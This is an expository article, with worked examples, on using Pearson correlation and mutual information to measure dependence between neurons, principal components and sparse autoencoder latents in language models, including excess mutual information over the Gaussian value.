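# Mutual information and correlation as measures of non-linear dependence between learned feature dimensions

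## Feature dimensions, correlation and mutual information

Correlation and mutual information both measure how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely their relationship follows a straight line. Mutual information, which comes from information theory, measures any departure from independence, whether linear or not. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, apply both measures to the coordinates of a network's internal representation. They do this to check whether two coordinates vary independently, because much of their work describes coordinates one at a time.

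### What a feature dimension is

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, that vector has 768 entries. Interpretability researchers look for "features" in these vectors but disagree about what the word means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions in activation space, elements of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit as meanings of the term, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must both predict a concept and causally affect it.

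For questions of dependence, a feature dimension is one real-valued coordinate of a representation, whether or not it stands for anything a person could name. Its activation is its value on one input or token.

The simplest case is a neuron, a single unit of the network. Neurons are natural coordinates in the hidden layers of a transformer's MLP blocks because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Barez and colleagues contrast these layers with the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. No operation there singles out the neuron axes, so a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction. The activation of a direction, given by a vector φ, is the projection φᵀh, where h is the model's vector for the token.

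Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions from data. The first principal component is the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a code z = σ(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z, called a latent, has its own direction, and the decoder multiplies each latent by its direction and sums the results. Training penalises both reconstruction error and activity in the code. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which about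 65 are non-zero on a given token, so the average latent is active on roughly one token in 385.

A trained network computes the same activation every time it processes the same text, so the activation is random only when the text is chosen at random. If we draw a token from a dataset and run the model on it, the recorded activation is a random variable. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the distribution of input tokens as inducing a distribution over feature values. In its example, a feature maps integer tokens to the integers themselves, so the feature's distribution is the frequency of each integer in the text. Recording two feature dimensions on the same tokens gives pairs of values, and correlation and mutual information are both properties of the joint distribution from which those pairs are drawn.

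A statement about dependence is always relative to a dataset and to which of its tokens are counted. Two neurons may vary independently over novels but together over computer code. Engels and colleagues count only the tokens on which a feature is active. Two dimensions can be independent on those tokens but strongly dependent over the whole text, because both switch on for the same tokens.

### Independence and correlation

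Two random variables X and Y are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their marginal distributions, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y), for every pair of values. Learning the value of X then doesn't change the distribution of Y. Engels and colleagues suggest that the latitude and longitude of place names might be independent.

Pearson's correlation looks at one aspect of the joint distribution. The covariance of X and Y is the average of (X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y), where the μs are the means. Correlation divides it by the two standard deviations,

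ρ = Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y),

which removes the units and confines the result to the range from −1 to 1.

The squared correlation ρ² is the share of the variance of Y that the best straight line in X explains. The line a + bX with the smallest mean squared error has slope b = Cov(X, Y)/σ_X², and the variance of Y left over around it is σ_Y²(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.6, the line explains 36% of the variance. At ρ = 0, the best line is flat and X is useless for linear prediction, though a curve might still predict Y well. Zero correlation therefore does not imply independence, although independence does imply zero correlation.

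This failure matters for principal components because they are uncorrelated by construction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activation vectors h. PCA finds an orthogonal matrix E for which Σ = EDEᵀ, with D diagonal. The coordinates along the principal components are Eᵀh, and their covariance matrix is EᵀΣE = D, so every pair of components has ρ = 0. This holds for any data, whether the activations come from a trained or an untrained model. Measuring the correlation between two principal components on the data that defined them therefore gives no evidence about whether they are dependent.

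Principal components are guaranteed to be uncorrelated only on the data used to compute them. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes them as "defined by the dataset at hand, not a priori". Components computed from one body of text can therefore be correlated on another, or on a subset of the original tokens.

PCA can leave higher-order dependence between coordinates. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) says the method aims to remove second-order dependencies, meaning those that show in covariances, and gives datasets in which other dependencies remain. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) also distinguish decorrelation from independence. If the data are jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates are also independent, so PCA removes all dependence between them. Other data need a stronger criterion than zero correlation. Independent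 component analysis (ICA) looks for coordinates that are as independent as possible, and *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) extends PCA by replacing its covariance constraint with a more general penalty on dependence.

### Entropy and mutual information

Mutual information is such a general criterion. Its definition starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it:

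H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A latent that is on for 10% of tokens and off for the rest has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is lower because guessing "off" is right 90% of the time.

The mutual information (MI) of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)) ].

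This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the joint distribution is from the product of the marginals, which it would equal if X and Y were independent. For continuous activations, integrals over densities replace the sums. MI is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Because it has no sign, it does not distinguish an increasing relationship from a decreasing one.

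Mutual information (MI) can be written as I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the average drop in uncertainty about Y on learning X. Equivalently, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), the extra code length needed to encode the two variables separately rather than as a pair. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability researchers often use MI to estimate how strongly a representation encodes an outside property, such as a concept or a label. Here, both variables are feature dimensions inside the model.

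A small table shows the arithmetic for two SAE latents, A and B, over 1,000 tokens, recording only whether each latent is on. The latents here are on much more often than those in the GPT-2 dictionary, to keep the numbers easy to read.

| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A off | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each latent is on for a tenth of the tokens. If the two were independent, both would be on for a hundredth of them, 10 tokens, and the remaining cells would hold 90, 90 and 810. Each cell contributes its actual probability times the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected:

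I(A; B) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.09) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.81)
= 0.0805 − 0.0588 + 0.0410
= 0.063 nats, or 0.090 bits.

The two mixed cells contribute negative amounts, but the total cannot be negative. Learning whether A is on reduces the uncertainty about B from 0.469 to 0.379 bits.

The correlation of the same pair is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44. The numerator is the actual rate of joint activity minus the rate expected under independence. In a two-by-two table, this difference determines how far all four cells depart from independence, so zero correlation implies independence. Correlation can be zero while mutual information is positive only when at least one variable takes three or more values, as real activations do.

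### Correlated activations and similar directions

Correlation between activations differs from the cosine similarity of two directions in activation space, though the two are easy to confuse. The cosine similarity of directions u and v is u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and once the directions are fixed, one can compute it without running the model. Engels and colleagues, for instance, group the dictionary elements of an SAE by cosine similarity to search for features that span several dimensions.

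The angle between two feature directions is easy to confuse with the correlation between their activations, because Pearson's correlation is also a cosine. It is the cosine between the two features' lists of activations over the dataset, each with its mean subtracted. Writers in the field sometimes conflate the two ideas. Barez and colleagues, for example, object that PCA requires orthogonal directions, whereas real features "correlate or partially overlap". Orthogonality concerns the angle between directions, but "correlate" usually refers to activations over inputs.

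The covariance matrix Σ connects the two. For activations read off as projections,

Corr(uᵀh, vᵀh) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

The right-hand side equals the cosine for every pair of directions only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Whitening produces this condition. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes it as rotating the data onto their principal components and then equalising the variances. Raw activations rarely meet the condition. The axes of two neurons are perpendicular, so their cosine is always zero, but their activations may have a correlation of 0.8. Projections onto directions that are not perpendicular can also be uncorrelated. For example, if h₁ has variance 1, h₂ has variance 2 and their covariance is −1, then h₁ and h₁ + h₂ are uncorrelated, although their directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), lie at 45 degrees and have a cosine of 0.71.

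SAE latents often fall into this last pattern. Engels and colleagues argue that an SAE tends to cover a genuinely two-dimensional feature with many dictionary elements at small angles to each other, because the sparsity penalty discourages activating two at once. Such latents seldom fire together. If two on/off latents are each active on one token in 385 and never on the same token, their correlation is about −0.003.

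### Why separate explanations assume independence

A network is too large to explain all at once, so researchers divide it into parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that brought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models, says the purpose is to find smaller units that "can be analysed in isolation". The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says SAEs enable the "independent analysis of features".

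Ayonrinde and colleagues say that interpreting features in isolation requires independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of a set of active features should be the sum of the explanations of each one. Their reason is that a dictionary of D latents has on the order of D² pairs, about 312 million for the GPT-2 dictionary, and nobody can check every latent against every other before saying what it does.

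Independent additivity is weaker than statistical independence because any decoder that adds up its directions satisfies it, however the latents vary. But statistical dependence between latents still makes them harder to interpret. If latent B is usually active when latent A is, the texts that activate A most strongly will partly illustrate B, and a description written from those texts will mix the two. Raising A while holding B fixed may also push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, which would make it unclear what the model's response reveals about normal operation.

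Encoding dependent latents separately also increases description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the latents' values. Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropies of the individual latents, which is correct only if the latents are independent. For a dependent pair, the sum is too large by exactly their MI. In the table above, A and B take 0.938 bits per token when encoded separately, while their joint entropy is 0.848 bits.

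They also ask when an SAE would do better to give the combination "A and B" its own latent. With the table's numbers, three mutually exclusive latents (A alone, B alone, both) take 0.859 bits, less than the original two. If A and B were independent but occurred at the same rates, the three latents would take 0.954 bits, more than the original two. Whether two latents are the right units therefore depends partly on how dependent they are on each other.

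Engels and colleagues go further for features that cannot be split into smaller ones. They hypothesize that a model's hidden state is a sum of features that may each have several dimensions. They assume that different features are independent, but allow the dimensions within a feature to depend on each other. Under this hypothesis, a researcher has to find out which coordinates belong together before interpreting any of them. Correlation cannot identify these groups among principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction.

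## Dependence that mutual information registers and correlation misses

Principal components are uncorrelated, so correlation misses any dependence left between them. This dependence can take several forms, only some of which would look like a curve on a scatter plot. Small artificial examples show the differences best because their MI can be calculated exactly. These examples are easier to interpret because MI is zero only when the variables are independent and does not depend on the scale used for either variable.

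### Zero only under independence

The proof needs one inequality: ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Let t = p(x)p(y)/p(x, y), which is the ratio in the definition of MI turned upside down. Summing over the pairs of values that can occur gives

−I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln t ≤ Σ p(x, y)(t − 1) = Σ p(x)p(y) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because p(x)p(y) sums to 1 over all pairs, and the sum here may omit some of them. MI is therefore never negative. It is zero only if t = 1 at every pair that can occur and p(x)p(y) = 0 at every pair that cannot. Together, these conditions mean that p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) everywhere, which is independence. The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of sums.

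If X can take the value x and Y can take the value y, but the two never occur together, then MI is positive regardless of the rest of the joint distribution. Some of the examples below rely on this condition.

### Unchanged by invertible changes of each variable

Replacing X with X′ = F(X), where F is smooth and invertible, leaves MI unchanged. The change multiplies both the joint density and the marginal density of X by |dx/dx′|, so this factor cancels in the ratio p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)). *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) gives this argument for changes to both variables at once. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for any continuous one-to-one function, including functions that map a single variable onto a curve in several dimensions.

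A function that sends different inputs to the same output can destroy information, so applying it to neurons can lower the MI between them but never raise it. ReLU, which many networks use, is one such function because it turns every negative value into zero.

Correlation keeps its magnitude only when each variable is shifted or rescaled, and a negative factor flips its sign. For a Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.5 and standard deviations of 1, replacing each variable by its exponential lowers the correlation to 0.38. If the standard deviations are 2, it falls to 0.12. In both cases, the MI is 0.144 nats before and after the transformation.

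Calsaverini and Vicente (2009), in *An information theoretic approach to statistical dependence*, explain the difference with copulas. A copula is the joint distribution of the variables after we replace each one by its quantile, which makes both marginals uniform. Any joint density is the product of its two marginal densities and a copula density. MI depends only on the copula, and *Mutual information is copula entropy* (2008) proves that it equals the negative of the copula's entropy. Correlation also depends on the marginals. Gaussianisation, which replaces each value by the normal score of its rank, therefore does not change the MI of continuous variables but usually changes their correlation.

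The invariance covers changes to each variable separately. Rotating the pair mixes the two variables, and that can create or remove dependence.

### The Gaussian value

For a jointly Gaussian pair, MI is a function of the correlation. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance σ² is the average of −ln p(y):

h(Y) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + E[(Y − μ)²]/(2σ²) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πeσ²).

(The letter h marks the entropy of a continuous variable, which can be negative.) Once we know X, Y is still Gaussian, but its variance shrinks to σ²(1 − ρ²), the variance left over around the best straight line. The drop in entropy is

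I_G(ρ) = ½ ln(2πeσ²) − ½ ln(2πeσ²(1 − ρ²)) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

| ρ | Variance explained by the line | I_G in nats | I_G in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.144 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.830 | 1.198 |

For weak correlations, I_G is close to ρ²/2, so halving a small ρ cuts it to about a quarter. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, I_G grows without limit.

At ρ = 0 the formula gives zero. In the examples that follow, the correlation is zero or does not exist, but the MI is positive.

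### A function: Y = X²

Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The mean of X is zero, so the covariance is E[XY] = E[X³] = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. Yet X determines Y completely. Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, and nothing about it remains uncertain once we know X. Therefore

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − 0 = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits, or 0.637 nats.

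That is more than the MI of a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.8.

This relationship is non-linear in the ordinary sense that Y follows a curve in X. The correlation is zero because the inputs fall symmetrically on both arms of the parabola, so the rising arm cancels the falling one. If X is instead uniform on {0, 1, 2}, the correlation is 0.96, even though the function is the same. A researcher who measures two feature dimensions on a different set of texts could see a similar jump without any change in the function linking them. Smith (2015), in *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity*, cites an early example of the same cancellation, in which y = cos(λx) has zero correlation with x.

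### A constraint on the support: the filled disc

Let X and Y be the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly at random from the unit disc. Each point (x, y) in the disc has a mirror image (x, −y), so the correlation is zero.

The joint density is 1/π, one over the area of the disc, which gives a joint entropy of h(X, Y) = ln π = 1.145 nats. The marginal density of each coordinate, which Perlman and Wellner (2011), in *Squaring the Circle and Cubing the Sphere*, set as a classroom exercise, is

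p(x) = (2/π)√(1 − x²).

Its entropy is h(X) = ln(π/2) − E[ln √(1 − X²)]. With X = sin θ, the average becomes (2/π)∫cos²θ ln(cos θ) dθ over angles from −π/2 to π/2, which equals ½ − ln 2. So h(X) = ln π − ½ = 0.645 nats, and h(Y) is the same. Hence

I(X; Y) = 2(ln π − ½) − ln π = ln π − 1 = 0.145 nats, or 0.21 bits.

A Gaussian pair needs a correlation of 0.5 to reach this mutual information. Here, given X = x, Y is uniform between −√(1 − x²) and √(1 − x²), so its average is zero for every x, and the best prediction of Y is a flat line even if curves are allowed. X still affects the range of Y, which shrinks from an interval of length 2 at x = 0 to one of length 0.87 at x = 0.9.

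The dependence here comes from the support, the set of points where the density is positive. X and Y can each be 0.9, but not at the same time, because the point (0.9, 0.9) lies outside the disc. Two continuous variables can be independent only if their support is a rectangle or some other product of two sets, since otherwise some combinations of individually possible values never occur.

Kraskov and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to check published values of mutual information. They considered a ring with a uniformly random angle and a radius between an inner limit a and 1. As a shrinks to zero, the ring becomes a disc, and the values Darbellay published in 1999 seemed to approach zero too. Kraskov and colleagues called that limit impossible because X and Y are dependent even at a = 0.

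Distributions with the same support can differ in how dependent their coordinates are. Perlman and Wellner describe another distribution on the same disc, with density 1/(2π√(1 − x² − y²)), which increases towards the edge. It is the joint distribution of two coordinates of a uniformly random point on the surface of a unit sphere. Each coordinate is uniform on [−1, 1], with entropy ln 2, and the joint entropy is ln 2π − 1, so the MI is 1 − ln(π/2) = 0.548 nats. That is almost four times the MI for the evenly filled disc, and the correlation is still zero.

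A support constraint can also come from the choice of axes. Let A and B be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so that the point (A, B) fills a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, which fill a diamond. These are still uncorrelated, but their MI is 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 nats, because when one is large in magnitude, the other is restricted to a small range. PCA cannot distinguish between the two sets of axes, because the variance is the same in every direction and any perpendicular pair can serve as principal components. A researcher who happened to get the diamond's axes would therefore measure dependence, even though A and B are independent.

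### Shared magnitude: two variables with a common scale

Let A and B each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S be 1 or 3 with equal probability, with all three independent. Set X = SA and Y = SB. X, Y and XY all average zero, so the correlation is zero. But X and Y are dependent, because |X| = |Y| = S. If X = −3, for example, Y must be 3 or −3. Knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y from two bits to one, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

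This dependence comes from shared magnitude, and the size of X carries information about Y but its sign does not. The same happens with continuous variables. If ln|X| = ln S + ln|A| and ln|Y| = ln S + ln|B|, with A and B independent of each other and of S, then the covariance of ln|X| and ln|Y| equals the variance of ln S.

The standard continuous example is the bivariate Student distribution. Start with two independent standard Gaussian variables and multiply both by √(ν/U), where U is a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Small values of ν make the scale more variable and the tails heavier. Czyż and colleagues give the resulting MI as

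c(ν) = f(ν) + f(ν + 2) − 2f(ν + 1), where f(x) = ln Γ(x/2) − (x/2)ψ(x/2),

Γ is the gamma function and ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of its logarithm. With ν = 1 this is the bivariate Cauchy distribution. Each variable then has entropy ln 4π = 2.531 nats and the pair has entropy ln 2π + 3 = 4.838 nats, so

I(X; Y) = 2 ln 4π − ln 2π − 3 = ln 8π − 3 = 0.224 nats, or 0.32 bits.

In the Cauchy case, the correlation is undefined rather than zero, because the tails are too heavy for the variances to exist. Any correlation computed from a finite sample here depends on the few most extreme points in the sample. The covariance exists for ν above 2, and at ν = 3 the correlation is exactly zero while the MI is 0.042 nats. As ν grows, the scale approaches a constant and the MI approaches zero.

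*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) states that MI in this example is not zero "in the presence of independence", which contradicts the proof above if taken literally. The initial Gaussian variables are independent, but the scaled variables are not. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) correctly states that X and Y share information through the magnitude.

As with the disc, the average of Y is zero whatever the value of X. In the Cauchy case, the spread of Y given X = x is proportional to √(1 + x²), so it is about ten times as wide at x = 10 as at x = 0. A large |X| therefore makes a large |Y| more likely, whereas on the disc it forces |Y| to be small. MI is positive in both cases and doesn't distinguish the two kinds of dependence.

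In both examples, the point has a uniformly random direction and a random distance R from the origin, so the distribution of R alone determines whether the coordinates are dependent. Among such circularly symmetric densities, only the Gaussian has independent coordinates, because if p(x)p(y) depends only on x² + y², then ln p(x) must be a constant plus a multiple of x². Any other distribution of R makes the coordinates dependent, even though every direction is equally likely and no curve relates X to Y.

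### A noise-free circle

Finally, let the distance be fixed at 1, so that X = cos Θ and Y = sin Θ, with Θ uniform over the full circle. The correlation is again zero, since cos Θ sin Θ averages to zero. Given X, Y can only be √(1 − X²) or −√(1 − X²).

The MI between X and Y is infinite, because a continuous variable has infinitely many digits and X determines all the digits of Y, leaving only the sign unknown. The definition of MI gives the same answer. The circle has no area, so the joint distribution has no density in the plane. *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) explains that a variable confined to a curve can have a density only per unit length. The points always fall on the circle, but they would do so with probability zero if X and Y were independent with the same marginals. Czyż and colleagues state the general rule that MI is infinite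 whenever the joint distribution gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under the product of the marginals.

Noise makes the value finite. Add independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation ε to each coordinate, and the circle becomes a thin ring. Each coordinate has an entropy close to ln(π/2), its value on the exact circle. The joint entropy is close to ln 2π for the position around the ring plus ½ ln(2πeε²) for the position across it. Subtracting gives

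I(X; Y) ≈ ln(1/ε) − 2.35 nats

for small ε, or about 4.6 nats at ε = 0.001. Each further halving of the noise adds roughly one bit.

The circle's MI is infinite because the relationship is noise-free, not because it is curved. A noise-free straight line also has infinite MI, as the Gaussian formula shows at ρ = 1. Czyż and colleagues give an exact result for a noisy line, Y = X + N, with X uniform on [0, 1] and N uniform between −ε and ε. For ε up to ½, the MI is ε − ln 2ε, which is 1.7 nats at ε = 0.1 and 3.9 nats at ε = 0.01. We can therefore infer low noise from a very large MI between two continuous variables, but little about the shape of their relationship.

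### What counts as a non-linear relationship

Writers often call all dependence beyond correlation "non-linear". Smith, for example, treats whatever dependence remains after a straight-line fit as the non-linear part. All the examples above are non-linear in this sense. Most readers will picture something narrower, in which one variable follows the other along a curve, and only some of the examples fit that picture.

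| Example | MI in nats | Kind of dependence | Average of Y given X | What X determines about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X² | 0.637 | Function | X² | Its value |
| Filled disc | 0.145 | Constraint on the support | 0 | Its range |
| Shared scale (Cauchy) | 0.224 | Shared magnitude | 0 | Its typical size |
| Noise-free circle | Infinite | Constraint on the support | 0 | Its size, but not its sign |

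Y = X² is a non-linear relationship in the ordinary sense. The circle is one too if a relationship can be an equation, x² + y² = 1, rather than a function. Like the disc, the circle is a constraint on the support, but it is so tight that only a curve is left. The disc and the shared scale are not relationships in this sense. A researcher who found 0.2 nats between two uncorrelated feature dimensions and looked for a curve linking them would find none in either case. Shared scale is especially worth suspecting in real networks, where a single quantity can stretch many activations at once.

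MI is so general that it does not distinguish between forms of dependence. Smith gives four noisy scatter plots that all have an MI of 1.32 nats: a rising line, a falling line, a sine wave and a bell shape. Stretching or reflecting X leaves MI unchanged, so MI does not show whether Y rises or falls with X, or whether it does so along a line or an exponential curve. Calsaverini and Vicente therefore separate dependence from concordance, the tendency of two variables to move in the same direction, which needs a signed measure.

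MI is also symmetric, meaning that I(X; Y) = I(Y; X). In the first example, X determines Y, but Y = 1 leaves X equally likely to be −1 or 1. Knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X from 1.585 bits to 0.667 bits on average, a drop of 0.918 bits, and knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y by the same amount. MI alone therefore doesn't show which variable is a function of the other, or which influences the other inside a model.

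An MI value is hard to interpret by itself. Smith points out that a correlation of 0.8 has a familiar meaning on a scale that ends at 1, but 0.8 nats has none because MI has no fixed upper limit. The Gaussian formula gives one reference point, since a Gaussian pair with an MI of 0.8 nats has a correlation of about 0.89. If the measured correlation is much lower, subtracting the MI of a Gaussian pair with the same correlation as the data from the measured MI gives a first indication of how much dependence the correlation misses.

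## Excess mutual information over the correlation-based value

The excess mutual information of a pair is its MI minus the Gaussian value at the same correlation:

excess = I(X; Y) − I_G(ρ) = I(X; Y) + ½ ln(1 − ρ²).

A jointly Gaussian pair has an excess of zero. Two principal components have ρ = 0 on the data that defined them, so their excess equals their MI.

The quantity has no settled name. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *k-Sliced Mutual Information*, call it a residual. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, treat the Gaussian value as a bound and discuss how far pairs are from saturating it. Anyone reporting an excess therefore has to state the formula and which correlation it uses, because transforming the variables first can change the result a lot.

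The excess can be negative, and it can be nonzero even when the relationship is a straight line. I_G(ρ) and the excess therefore do not, in general, separate the dependence into linear and non-linear parts.

### A difference of two divergences

Let p be the joint density of X and Y, with marginals p_X and p_Y. Let g be the Gaussian density with the same means, variances and correlation, with marginals g_X and g_Y. The logarithm in the definition of MI splits into three:

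ln [p/(p_X p_Y)] = ln [p/g] + ln [g/(g_X g_Y)] − ln [p_X p_Y/(g_X g_Y)].

Now average every term over p. The left side becomes the MI. The first term on the right becomes D(p‖g), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the joint distribution from the Gaussian. The middle term is the logarithm of a ratio of Gaussian densities, which is a quadratic polynomial in x and y, so its average depends only on the means, variances and covariance. Those are the same under p as under g, and the average is therefore I_G(ρ), just as it would be for a Gaussian pair. The last term becomes the divergence of the product of the marginals from the product of the Gaussian marginals. Rearranging gives

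excess = D(p‖g) − D(p_X p_Y‖g_X g_Y).

Goldfeld and colleagues prove this for MI averaged over random projections of two vectors, and the formula above is their result for single variables. *Almost Perfect Privacy for Additive Gaussian Privacy Filters* (Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, 2016) derives an equivalent version and calls a single variable's divergence from its matching Gaussian its "non-Gaussianness". In those terms, the excess is the non-Gaussianness of the pair minus the non-Gaussianness of X and of Y.

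For the filled disc, the KL divergence of the joint distribution from the Gaussian with the same covariance is 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 nats. The divergence of each coordinate from the Gaussian with the same variance is 0.081 nats. Subtracting the two coordinate divergences from the joint divergence leaves an excess of 0.145 nats. This equals the full MI found earlier because the correlation-based value is zero when ρ = 0.

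The excess can be negative even though it is the difference between two non-negative divergences. It also changes when the marginals do, even if the dependence between the variables stays the same. For instance, exponentiating the earlier Gaussian pair with ρ = 0.5 and standard deviations of 2 lowers I_G from 0.144 to 0.007 nats but does not change the MI. The excess therefore rises from zero to 0.137 nats, and a researcher could produce the same change just by recording activations on a different scale.

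### Correlation alone sets no lower bound

Kraskov and colleagues, who introduced the nearest-neighbour estimator of MI, claimed in an appendix that the covariance matrix sets a lower bound on MI, which would mean the excess could never be negative. Grassberger, an author of both papers, retracted the claim with Foster six years later. The original proof used Lagrange multipliers to look for the distribution with the least MI at a given covariance. This correctly gave the joint Gaussian as a candidate, but the Gaussian is in general a saddle point rather than a minimum.

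Foster and Grassberger give a simple counterexample. With probability 1 − ε, the pair sits exactly at the point (1, 1). With probability ε, X and Y are independent Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The only thing X reveals about Y is which of the two cases applies, so the MI cannot exceed the entropy of that choice, −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The correlation works out as

ρ = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + σ²),

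which approaches 1 as σ shrinks. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, ρ is 0.99 and the Gaussian value is 1.96 nats, but the MI is only 0.056 nats. The excess is about −1.90 nats.

Foster and Grassberger think such a case is unlikely in real applications "except for outliers". Sparse autoencoder latents, which have many exact zeros, may be a worse case than the two had in mind.

The bound does hold if both marginals are Gaussian. The second divergence in the identity is then zero, which leaves

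excess = D(p‖g) ≥ 0,

with equality only if the pair is jointly Gaussian. This is the corrected form of the claim.

One Gaussian marginal is enough to make the excess non-negative, as Bowsher and Voliotis (2014) prove in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*. If X is Gaussian, the excess is D(p‖g) − D(p_Y‖g_Y), which cannot be negative because the divergence between joint distributions is at least as large as the divergence between their marginals.

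### Gaussianising the marginals first

Invertible transformations of each variable do not change MI, so a researcher can make the marginals Gaussian before computing the correlation, usually with a rank-based method.

1. Rank the N recorded values of X from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random.
2. Divide each rank r by N + 1, which gives a quantile strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Replace the quantile u by its normal score Φ⁻¹(u), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability u.
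4. Do the same for Y separately, keeping each pair of values together.
5. Compute the correlation ρ* of the scores, and subtract I_G(ρ*) from the MI.

For example, suppose the activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 3 and 40. Their quantiles are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. The corresponding normal scores are −0.97, −0.43, 0, 0.43 and 0.97, so the outlying 40 no longer dominates the correlation.

Gaussianisation undoes the exponentials in the earlier example, returning the correlation to 0.5 and the excess to zero. More generally, the excess after Gaussianisation is the divergence of the scores' joint distribution from a Gaussian, so its true value cannot be negative. Sampling error can still make a finite-sample estimate negative.

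In *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables*, Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues (2016) present a machine learning method for finding hidden factors that account for the dependence among many variables. The method uses formulas that are exact only for Gaussian data. They advise Gaussianising each variable first, so that the Gaussian expression for MI is at least a lower bound on the true value.

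Foster and Grassberger prefer to stop at the ranks, which are uniformly distributed. The correlation between ranks is Spearman's coefficient S, and they numerically compute the smallest MI compatible with each value of S. At S = 0.80, this minimum is 0.475 nats, while the Gaussian formula would give 0.512 nats. Putting Spearman's coefficient into I_G therefore overstates the bound and can make the excess slightly negative again.

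One side effect of Gaussianisation is that two principal components, though uncorrelated as recorded, may have correlated normal scores. Their Gaussianised excess is then smaller than their raw excess.

The Gaussianised excess can also miss curves, because it is zero whenever an increasing transformation of each variable would make the pair jointly Gaussian. For example, if X is Gaussian and Y = exp(X + ε), where ε is independent Gaussian noise, a scatter plot shows an obvious curve but the excess is zero. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. If the scale of an activation is arbitrary, a curve that such a transformation can straighten is of little interest. But later layers of a network take the untransformed activation as input, so the curve may affect what they compute.

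### Binary variables

Pairs of binary variables are a good test of the definition because correlation captures all the dependence between them, as in the earlier table of latents A and B. A measure of dependence beyond correlation should therefore be zero for every such pair.

Suppose two units are each on for 5% of tokens, and always on the same ones. Their correlation is 1. Their MI is the entropy of either unit, 0.286 bits or 0.199 nats, because the state of one determines the state of the other. The Gaussian value at ρ = 1 is infinite, since a continuous variable can carry unlimited information about its copy. The MI between two on/off units can't exceed the entropy of either one, so the excess is minus infinity.

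Now suppose the two units are each on for 5% of tokens but never on the same one. The correlation is (0 − 0.0025)/0.0475 = −0.053, and the MI is

I = 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.0475) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.9025) = 0.0026 nats.

The MI is nearly twice the Gaussian value of 0.0014 nats implied by the correlation. This excess does not reflect hidden non-linear structure. The units exclude each other, and the negative correlation already shows this. A researcher who compared the two values might well mistake the excess for such structure.

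Latents A and B fall between these cases. Their correlation of 0.44 gives a Gaussian value of 0.110 nats, but their MI is 0.063 nats, so the excess is −0.047 nats. In these three examples, the excess is negative for units that fire together and positive for units that tend not to.

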